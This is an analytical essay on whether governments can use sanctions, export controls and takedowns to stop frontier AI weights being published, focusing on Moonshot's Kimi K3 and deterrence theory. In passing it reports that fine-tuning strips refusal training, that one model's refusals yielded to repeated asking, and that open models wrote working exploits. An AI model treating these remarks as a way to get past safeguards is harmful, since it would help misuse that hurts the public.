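# Coercive enforcement against states and firms that release frontier AI weights

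## Open weights and the means of coercion

Coercive enforcement against the release of AI models is the use of threats and force, from economic sanctions to military strikes, to stop a company or state from publishing the weights of a frontier model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to input. A developer produces them by training the model, which takes a great deal of computing power, but the resulting file is as easy to copy as any other. A model has open weights if its developer has published that file for anyone to download, run and modify.

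For much of 2026, American officials warned Chinese developers of open-weight models that sanctions might follow. As of 20 November, they had not restricted or punished any of these companies, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

### What a release hands over

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines, without sending requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). Hobbyists and global firms alike can adapt the model and keep their data to themselves, as *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can make a model better at French contract law, but it can also undo the model's training to refuse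 harmful requests.

Open-weight models are less open than open-source software. Anyone may read, change and redistribute open-source code, but developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data and often much of the training code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Licences also vary. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, both released in 2025, allow almost any use. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in 2026 under a custom licence that requires some businesses selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, TechInformed reported. Licences do little to stop people who ignore them, and *Beyond the Binary* cites the Chinese military's alleged use of Meta's open models, which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

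A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. A government can also order the developer to cut people off, but such an order would not affect copies of open weights that people had already downloaded. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

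### Who releases, and how far behind they are

Most of the capable open models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. American firms also release open weights, including Meta (Muse Glimmer), Nvidia (Nemotron) and Reflection AI (Beam), as does Mistral in France. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 Chinese releases above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on one public leaderboard in December 2025. The main releasers are therefore outside the jurisdiction of the US government, which has talked more than any other about coercing them.

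How far open models trail the closed frontier depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. It found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged by four months on average since January, or 8 points on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. The uncertainty ranges around those two scores overlap, so four months is a rough figure.

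The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of cyber capability, which worries governments most at present. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model four months older. On simulated attacks against a corporate network, it matched one nearly seven months older, though AISI regards that comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that closed ones made in April 2026.

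*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of joint testing by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It never achieved full control of a target on 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the strongest closed models did so on about 20. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, against a network that had no active defenders.

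The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* in October 2026, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capability. All these estimates may somewhat understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot have seen in advance. About half a year is a fair working figure, give or take a few months.

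### The quarrel over stopping releases

People who want to stop the most capable releases first cite the risk of misuse. Developers can monitor use, filter requests and ban users only while they control access, and they lose that control permanently when they publish the weights. The safeguards released with the weights are weak. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers only had to ask again a few times, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, already public but not yet shipped to users, into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

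Voluntary standards also fail if a single developer holds out. If every developer but one withholds a dangerous model, everyone can still get one from the developer that publishes. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that a company could freely publish, after minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another had judged too dangerous to release. Some people move from supporting voluntary standards to supporting coercion for this reason. But the evidence so far is mostly about what models can do in tests. Özcan and colleagues conceded that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but argued that waiting for it could be a serious mistake.

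Opponents of restriction have several good arguments. Open models are cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long network-attack run cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A hospital or bank can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, and safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. Users who hold the weights also can't lose them because a supplier changes its policy or because of an order like the one of 12 June. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts this last point in political terms, arguing that users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open.

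Defenders use these models too. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, turned to GLM-5.2 for help when OpenAI's agents breached its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Hedlin objects that an American ban would leave the Chinese models in circulation and give them the rest of the world's users.

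Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, Lawfare reported. Many of the signatories make money from open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* says that OpenAI also signed the letter, and cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. These commercial interests are a reason to judge the arguments separately from those who make them.

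Few participants defend either extreme. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have the same duty to reduce risk as everyone else. The Astral Codex Ten essay predicts that governments will ban open weights after the first serious harm, so it advises against spending political capital on a ban beforehand. Its argument depends on small disasters arriving before large ones. The essay acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack may come in time to serve as a warning.

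### Punishment, denial and compellence

Deterrence means preventing an act that the target has not yet committed. An enforcer, the state or coalition that makes the threat, can deter by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act, such as freezing the target's assets if it publishes the weights. Deterrence by denial makes the act impossible or unlikely to succeed, for instance by keeping a developer from getting the chips it would need to train the model.

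Publishing a file is so easy that an enforcer can hardly prevent the upload itself. Denial therefore has to target either the training that produces a model worth releasing or what the releaser (the firm, state or person that publishes the weights) hopes to gain. Moonshot, for example, can earn income through its licence, which requires certain businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to reach an agreement with it. An enforcer with authority over those businesses can reduce that income without acting against Moonshot directly.

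Compellence is the use of threats or continuing pressure to make a target do something, or stop something it has begun. Once weights are published, an enforcer can no longer deter that release or compel the releaser to undo it, because the releaser no longer controls the copies. The enforcer can still demand that the firm take down the official copy or keep its next model closed. Such demands tend to be harder to comply with than deterrent ones because the firm has to give in publicly, whereas a firm that heeds a deterrent threat can say it never meant to publish.

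The instruments differ in whom they hit and when, as well as in how they work.

| Instrument | Who bears it | When it acts | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of chips and cloud computing | Firm | Before training | Denial |
| Sabotage of a training project | Firm or state | Before publication | Denial |
| Military strike | State | Before publication | Denial; the threat of it also works as punishment |
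| Fines, damages and prison | Firm or individual | Threat before, penalty after | Punishment |
| Sanctions and trade blacklists | Firm | Threat before, penalty after | Punishment for one release, denial of inputs for the next |
| Takedown orders, liability for hosting | Host | After publication | Denial of distribution |
| Procurement bans, market exclusion, disclosure duties | User, and the firm through lost custom | Mostly after publication | Punishment |
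| Trade or diplomatic penalties on a government | State | Threat before, penalty after | Punishment, or compellence to restrain its firms |

Measures against hosts and users are the easiest to apply because their targets are often in the enforcer's own country. However, hosts and users are also the least involved in the decision to publish the weights.

### Three grounds for coercion

A government may want to coerce a releaser because of the release itself, because of how the firm made the model, or because of the country the firm comes from. Public debate about Kimi K3 involved all three reasons at once and often conflated them. Each reason requires different evidence and has different effects. A threat deters a firm from publishing its weights only if the firm expects a lighter penalty for keeping them private.

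The United States has held back from enforcement against the release of weights itself. On 4 August 2026 the White House told American AI companies that its voluntary safety testing would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The United States came closest to enforcement when, as the New York Times reported, the White House favoured banning particular models on national security grounds, and even then the candidates were Chinese. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models advises developers to take safety measures before release, whether the weights are open or closed.

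Most of the threats have concerned how the firm made the model, and they involve two separate accusations. One is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In July 2026 the White House alleged that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable to create Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. The other is the use of chips that American export rules were meant to keep from Chinese firms. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's latest processors and had further computing power in Thailand, according to Singh, in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that firms that illegally copied American technology could face sanctions or a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties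 that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods and technology. Both accusations could equally be made against a firm that kept its weights secret, and neither applies to a firm that trained a dangerous model honestly and then released its weights.

Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the department had listed no Chinese company over distillation by mid-October. On 16 November, however, the government issued rules against remote access to advanced American processors, which Chinese developers had been renting in foreign data centres, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The rules work by denying access, and they apply to Chinese developers of closed models as much as to those of open ones.

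Washington's other ground for action is a model's nationality, and so far it has acted mostly against users. Zhou lists procurement bans among the measures in place. The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, runs a customer-service agent on Qwen. Such a rule would apply to users of Qwen but not to users of Meta's Muse Glimmer, regardless of what either model can do. The government has also been inconsistent about its own use. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to let the public search proposed regulations.

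## Why enforcement has to act before publication

Kimi K3 is a good example of how quickly an enforcer loses the chance to prevent a release, because Moonshot announced its schedule in advance and other companies described what they did on release day.

### From a training run to thousands of copies

When training ends, the developer has a set of files on its own storage. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in four bits each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes (TB). Some parts of the model need more precision, so the published files total 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). They would fit on a 2 TB home computer drive.

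The developer makes further copies of the weights before anyone outside can download the model, both for its testers and for the servers behind any paid service. Moonshot began selling access to K3 on 16 July 2026, so it was running copies on its own servers for eleven days before it published the weights. Uploading files of this size takes hours, but a developer can upload them privately and then make the page public, so outsiders see only the last step.

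About seven hours before K3's release, its countdown page on Hugging Face, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed 1,821 people waiting. According to 李 (2026), in *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3*, a report in a Chinese business newspaper, nearly 3,700 developers were waiting half an hour before the release, and the page collected more than 4,000 likes in its first 30 minutes. Other companies were soon running the model, which is better evidence of copying than likes are. Willison found seven providers of K3 that same day on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies that run models. Huawei and Alibaba's cloud business announced same-day support, as did Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks outside China. Some of these firms had probably prepared with Moonshot's help, perhaps with early copies of the weights.

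Copying takes little time on a good connection. The K3 files contain about 12.5 trillion bits, so downloading them at one gigabit per second, a speed many households can buy, takes about three and a half hours. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds and for Kimi K2, the one-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot published in July 2025. Downloads would take longer if the servers were busy.

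| Version | Size | 100 megabits per second | 1 gigabit per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, as published | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| Kimi K3, compressed | 594 GB | 13 hours | 79 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Kimi K2, as published | 1.09 TB | 24 hours | 2.4 hours | 15 minutes |
| Kimi K2, compressed | 245 GB | 5.4 hours | 33 minutes | 3 minutes |

Kimi K2 had more than 400,000 downloads in a month and averaged 16,000 a day, or about eleven a minute, according to KrASIA's *Kimi K2 leads Hugging Face rankings* (2025). Download counts are a poor guide to the number of separate copies, since one user may download the same model many times. They also understate the popularity of large models, because people download small models much more, according to Lambert's *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (2026). But a model can't be recalled once even a few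 complete copies are in other hands.

Some people copy model weights to make sure they keep access to them. The founder of an American AI company urged others to download Kimi K3 so that nobody could ever take it away from them, according to *刚刚Kimi K3开源！*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. AtomicChat's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* is a collection of compressed versions of the model, and AtomicChat also keeps a mirror of the original. It says that most people cannot run any of the files and describes the collection partly as an archive for when hardware catches up. Even so, the collection had 8,303 downloads in a month.

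Compression stores each parameter with fewer bits, with some loss of quality. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed model files, reports in its guide *Kimi K3* that a 594 GB version picks the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the full model about 79% of the time, and an 861 GB version about 90% of the time. These figures don't measure whether the smaller version can still write a working exploit, so an enforcer would need to test that separately.

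### The argument and its premises

Enforcement has to act before publication because nobody can recall the copies once a model's weights are released, and anyone who holds a copy can remove its safeguards. The harm is therefore determined at publication, and a later penalty cannot undo it.

Model weights are almost impossible to recall once published. An enforcer could order Hugging Face and the larger mirrors to delete the files, much as courts have ordered websites to take down published code. But this would prevent further spread only if the files were deleted before anyone finished downloading them, which takes about 20 minutes for a data centre with a ten-gigabit connection. After that, anyone with a copy can upload the model again. Deletion can still make a model harder to find, which may matter for casual users.

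Once weights are public, an enforcer can't take the model offline as the American government did with Anthropic's closed models. Fable 5 went online on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday, as ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounted. Access returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, so the government could reverse its decision after three weeks. A government that wrongly delays an open release can also change its mind, though users go without the model in the meantime. If it wrongly allows the release, it can't undo the mistake. That is a good reason to decide before publication, but not to block every model about which someone has doubts.

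The claim about safeguards also holds for now. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with the guardrails deliberately removed. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its open model gpt-oss for extra safety tests, in which it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks. It concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and released it, and hundreds of versions without guardrails followed. OpenAI was right to test this way, because an open release should be judged by what the model can do after someone has tampered with it.

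Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, for instance by erasing dangerous knowledge from a model. Critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or fail against determined users. Özcan and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss the methods. If such a safeguard worked, the case for coercion would be much weaker, because an enforcer could ask for the safeguard and let the release go ahead.

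Publication determines who can get the model, but it does not fix the amount of harm, which also depends on how well others defend themselves. An exploit for an old Firefox flaw is useless against someone who has installed the fix. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter security standards for critical infrastructure and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can adopt both after a release. But these measures take time and money, and the people who pay for them had no say in the decision to publish.

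A penalty can't undo the release that provoked it, but it could have prevented that release if the developer had expected it. The enforcer can therefore impose the penalty after publication, but it has to make the threat beforehand, and the developer has to believe it.

### Hardware, hosts and the passage of time

The best objection to acting before publication is that few people can run the largest models. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026) cites a Reuters report that most users are unlikely to deploy K3 themselves because the hardware costs so much. Digital Trends expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer it at scale (*China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*). If nearly everyone uses K3 through a host, governments can still control most of its use after publication by regulating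 the hosts.

The hardware figures support part of this. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors to run Kimi K3 as a commercial service, according to Northflank, a company that rents out computing infrastructure. A private user can manage with much less. The smallest compressed version needs about 610 GB of memory and ran at 36 tokens a second on four Nvidia B200 processors, according to Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*. AtomicChat ran a similar version on one server with no graphics processors and got 1.8 tokens a second. At that speed, a reply of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, takes nine minutes. An automated task that used a million tokens would take more than six days on the server, but under eight hours on the four B200s.

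Amateurs therefore depend on hosts, but states don't, and well-funded criminal gangs probably don't either. A middle option is to rent processors and load the weights onto them privately, which Northflank offers to help customers do. To prevent this, an enforcer would have to regulate companies that rent out processors as well as those that sell access to K3.

Hosts are also spread across many countries, and some see little of what their users do. Featherless, which sells access to K3, advertises that it keeps no logs of customers' requests. An enforcer could order such a company to drop the model but could not expect it to hand over records of past misuse.

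Smaller models depend on hosts even less. Unsloth's *Kimi K2* describes a compressed version of that model that runs at about five tokens a second on a single 24 GB graphics card with 256 GB of ordinary memory. Many enthusiasts could assemble such a machine. The protection from hardware costs depends on the size of the dangerous model and on whom the enforcer fears. Regulating hosts is a reasonable response to mass misuse by people without much money, but it would do little against a capable attacker who needs only one private copy.

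A released model keeps all its abilities even after newer models weaken the commercial case for using it. Critics of early enforcement can still point out that today's best open model will soon be ordinary. For cyberattacks, this probably helps a good deal, because defenders gain newer tools and repair the flaws an old model can find. It helps less with biological weapons, where workable instructions could remain dangerous for decades. An enforcer also has a reason to seek even a temporary delay before publication, because defenders can use an extra six months to prepare.

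An enforcer could make it harder for a company that buys K3 from Moonshot to get the help, updates and contract it may want. The weights would still work without these, and users would mainly lose the next version. Unsloth and AtomicChat both wrote their own software to run K3 on llama.cpp, a popular program for using models locally, before the program's main version supported it. Moonshot had also published several of the tools it used to train the model.

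A penalty may still deter that next version. Moonshot released K2, K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code in roughly the year before K3, so an enforcer that punished it for one model would soon find out whether it published another. Moonshot was also reportedly discussing a Hong Kong stock market listing with Goldman Sachs, which a penalty could disrupt. Punishing Moonshot might deter other developers too. Most of the case for penalties after publication therefore holds. It fails only where a single release is so harmful that deterring the next one would be little comfort.

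### Where an enforcer could step in

An enforcer can act at several points between the sale of chips and the use of the finished model, but the earlier it acts, the less it knows about what it is stopping.

| Point | What the enforcer can observe | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Sales and shipments, though not all smuggling | Refuse export licences | Hits closed and open models alike |
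| Training | Large data centres and some cloud rentals | Cut off rented computing, or sabotage the project | Nobody outside may know whether the weights will be public |
| Between training and publication | The model's abilities, if a hosted service exists, and sometimes a release date | Test the model, threaten penalties, negotiate a delay | The developer decides how long this period lasts |
| Upload | Very little until the page is public | Order a website to refuse or remove the files | The developer can use another site |
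| Hosting | Which companies advertise the model, but not private use | Make hosts liable, or order them to stop | Private copies and foreign hosts remain |

At the upload stage, the enforcer knows exactly what is being released but has almost no time to act. The US government has some power over Hugging Face because it is an American company, but Chinese developers can also publish on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba.

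An enforcer has the most time to act against hosting. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Moonshot's licence would make some hosts easier to identify, because it requires a separate agreement with any business that sells access to models and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $20 million over 12 months. But an order to American hosts would leave the model available elsewhere, and National Law Review noted that users can host the leading Chinese models anywhere in the world.

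The most promising time for enforcement is between training and publication. The model exists by then, so an enforcer can judge it by its abilities rather than by the number of chips used to train it, and can still ask for a delay in publication.

### The warning before a release

Governments had eleven days of such warning with Kimi K3. Moonshot opened its hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by the 27th. Outsiders could use the model in the meantime, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) already cited a British test of K3's cyber capability when it reported the publication. A test through a hosted service may understate the danger of the weights, because the testers can't fine-tune the model as its future users will.

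A government can act in eleven days. The US Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 within days of its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent talked of sanctions over distillation during the K3 interval, but Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

The Chinese government had more direct power over the release. According to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), possibly including limits on sending weights abroad. By October there was a formal proposal for new controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, read it as a sign that Beijing could stop the outflow but was not yet doing so. A Chinese order not to publish would reach Moonshot before the upload, and Moonshot could hardly ignore it.

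An enforcer can't count on the next developer to give the same notice. Moonshot had commercial reasons to launch the service before the weights, since for eleven days anyone who wanted K3 had to buy it from Moonshot. Demand was so high that the company suspended new subscriptions within 48 hours for lack of computing power. A developer that expected a government to act against it during this interval could give up those sales and publish the weights on the first day.

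## When a threat to punish release is credible

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on schedule even though the US government had just threatened it with sanctions. The company may have thought the threat was empty, or it may have expected the same punishment either way. These explanations call for different remedies, and a simple model of the decision helps distinguish them.

### The releaser's choice

Suppose a releaser gains B by publishing a model's weights instead of keeping them private. The gain may come in users as much as in money. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes a product director at Z.ai who thought his company had to be open for now for people to use its models. If the enforcer punishes the releaser, the releaser loses C. Let p be the chance of punishment after release, and q the chance of the same punishment if the releaser keeps the weights private.

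On average, publishing is worth B − pC to the releaser and withholding is worth −qC. The releaser does better by withholding only if

(p − q) × C > B.

Suppose a firm gains B = 10 from publishing and loses C = 40 if punished, in millions of dollars or any other unit. Let p be the probability of punishment if it publishes and q the probability if it holds back. If p = 0.3 and q = 0, publishing adds an expected loss of 12, which is more than the gain, so the firm holds back. If q rises to 0.1, publishing adds an expected loss of only 8, so the firm publishes. The penalty is as large as before and just as likely to follow a release, but the threat fails because the firm now risks punishment even if it holds back.

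| p | q | C | Expected loss that publishing adds | Releaser's choice when B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 40 | 12 | Withhold |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 40 | 8 | Publish |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 40 | 8 | Publish |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 60 | 12 | Withhold |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 400 | 0 | Publish |

In the last row, the penalty is forty times the gain and almost certain, but it does not affect the decision because the target faces the same penalty whether or not it releases the weights.

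The values of p and q are the releaser's beliefs, which an enforcer can influence but not set. C differs between firms. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Moonshot relies heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its processors. Losing access to American technology would probably hurt Moonshot more. B can change over time. Once a firm has promised weights by a certain date, withholding them would disappoint every developer waiting for them, so a threat is more likely to work if it is made before the announcement.

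### The enforcer's choice after publication

Economists call the harm from a release sunk, because no later penalty can reduce it. Punishment also has downsides for the enforcer (K), which may include lost trade, retaliation and complaints from its own companies. Its benefit to the enforcer (V) comes from future cases, mainly from deterring later releases. An enforcer that weighs the two will punish only if V is greater than K.

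Suppose a release would do harm worth 100, and that K = 15 and V = 5. Before the release, the enforcer would gladly commit to giving up 15 if that prevented it. After the release, punishing would mean giving up 15 to gain 5, so the enforcer does nothing. A releaser that knows these numbers estimates p to be zero and publishes. The harm of 100 does not affect the enforcer's later decision, so a threat does not become credible just because the model is very dangerous. The danger may make the threat credible indirectly, if a disaster would make voters demand punishment or make the next release much more important to prevent.

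In practice, releasers don't know exactly what the enforcer would lose or gain by punishing them. A firm's belief that p = 0.3 might mean it thinks there is a 30% chance that this government cares enough about future cases to accept the losses.

Game theorists call a set of plans subgame perfect if everyone would still want to follow their plan at every point where they might have to act, including points the plans are meant to prevent. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced this test in 1965. A parent's threat to cancel the family holiday fails the test if the parent wants the holiday too. A government's threat to impose a costly sanction also fails if the government would rather not impose it when the time comes.

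A government that already wants to weaken a foreign competitor sees punishment as a benefit, so it can easily convince a firm that it will punish a release (p is high). But it will struggle to convince the firm that it won't be punished if it withholds the weights (q is also high).

### Making the threat hold

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain power over others by limiting its own later choices. An enforcer can apply this idea by ensuring that it loses more if it fails to punish, or by handing the decision to someone else.

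Reputation works by raising V. An enforcer that expects many more releases may accept a loss on the first so that developers believe its next threat. Selten showed in 1978 that this reasoning can fail if everyone knows which case will be the last. The enforcer has no reason to punish that one, so it has no reputation to protect in the case before it, and so on back to the first. Two 1982 papers, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that reputation can still matter if developers think there is even a small chance that the enforcer really prefers to punish. An ordinary enforcer then gains by behaving as if it had that preference.

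Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), examined crises of the 1930s and the Cold War and concluded that leaders judged threats by their opponent's present power and interests, not by whether it had kept its word before. If he is right, punishing one developer would do less to deter the next than theories of reputation suggest. To build a reputation before a really dangerous release, an enforcer would also have to impose a heavy penalty for an earlier model that had done little harm, which would be hard to defend at home or to allies.

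A legislature could make the penalty automatic, such as by requiring the government to list a firm within 30 days of its publishing a model above a defined level of capability. This removes the temptation not to punish, and it lowers q because firms know exactly what to avoid. But someone still has to decide whether a model exceeds that level, and American sanctions laws often let the president waive a penalty in the national interest. An automatic rule would also force the enforcer to punish in some cases where doing so would be foolish, such as when someone steals the weights despite the developer's efforts to prevent it. Even so, this seems the best of the remedies if regulators can measure the relevant capability.

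Delegation gives the decision to punish to a court or an independent regulator that isn't responsible for trade or diplomacy. This makes a threat more credible only if political leaders cannot overrule that body. The heads of the US Treasury and Commerce Department, which run the main sanctions and export lists, serve at the president's pleasure, so their threats are only as credible as his willingness to carry them out. Beijing appears to understand this. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry said Beijing recognised that American agencies have "different practices" and was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted.

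In a coalition, several governments impose the penalty together, which raises C and spreads K. Without one, a firm can look for a supplier elsewhere. Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to rent computing power in Europe since its access in Asia came under threat, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But coalition members are tempted to let the others bear the cost, so an informal agreement may collapse once one member stands to lose a large contract.

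All these measures change p or C. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat also needs a promise not to punish a target that complies, because a target that expects to suffer anyway has no reason to comply. In the model, that promise lowers q. The enforcer can also reward restraint. With p = 0.3, q = 0.1 and C = 40, the threat fell short by 2. If the firm was also sure of a benefit worth 3 for keeping its weights private, such as a licence to buy chips, the threat and the reward together would be worth 11 and the firm would hold back. Without the reward, the enforcer would have to raise the penalty from 40 to more than 50. But other firms might then announce releases in the hope of being rewarded for cancelling them.

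An enforcer's assurances are usually hard to believe because an enforcer that gets its way can come back and ask for more. A firm that keeps its weights private has some protection against this because it can still publish them later, whereas a country that destroys its weapons may not be able to rebuild them if the other side cheats. The option to publish loses value as the model ages, so it protects the firm for months rather than years.

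### Releasers whom the threat does not move

Most capable open-weight systems come from companies with investors and customers, and the model describes such companies fairly well, but it works badly for someone who publishes on principle. A researcher who thinks advanced AI should belong to everybody may be willing to pay a fine, and might even welcome the publicity of a trial.

Other releasers do weigh the consequences but expect to lose little. A failing company cannot lose more than it has, and one that Washington has already cut off from American chips would lose little from a second ban. A person who expects to remain anonymous puts p close to zero. A firm's own government can also cover part of its losses. If it would cover 30 of the 40 that the firm stands to lose, the firm's own C falls to 10. With B = 10, even certain punishment would only match the gain.

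For a Chinese firm, the government's wishes may matter more than any American penalty. Uren notes that Beijing has promoted AI as a global public good, and a company that openly yielded to Washington could get into trouble at home. An enforcer may therefore do better to threaten or bargain with the state rather than the firm. It has to rely on denial against releasers whom nobody can threaten.

### The threats against Moonshot

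Moonshot opened its hosted Kimi K3 service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. In blind comparisons, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). American technology shares fell. Moonshot was already under suspicion in the United States because Anthropic had said in February that it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to the firm.

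Treasury Secretary Bessent made the first threat on 21 July, telling Fox Business that the government would examine prominent Chinese models and could sanction their developers if they had stolen from American companies. He added that the administration supported open-source models, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*. On 22 July, White House science adviser Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill American models, switching between access methods to avoid detection, and using restricted Nvidia chips. Bessent then wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation amounting to theft, according to NDTV's *China Accuses US Of "AI Hegemonism" Amid Row Over Copied Models*.

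Moonshot replied that K3's improvement came from changes to its architecture. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, gave this some support when he wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. Uren cited Ball's comment on 24 July, three days before publication, and shared his doubts. But he still took the threat seriously and thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List.

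Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the American industry letter against broad restrictions the same day. It had 25 signatories at first, according to ComplexDiscovery, and more than 270 by 3 August. In the text, which appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories conceded that open weights carry real risks but argued against prohibition because defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to address unlawful copying through targeted measures. Amazon and Google signed, but Anthropic is not on the list.

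The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot. Shepard (2026) observes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. Nearly 200 American start-ups were more direct, urging President Trump and other officials not to block access to Chinese open models, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Neither group was defending theft, so the government could have punished Moonshot for distillation without rejecting either request. But the letters showed that many American companies would object if the punishment spread to users.

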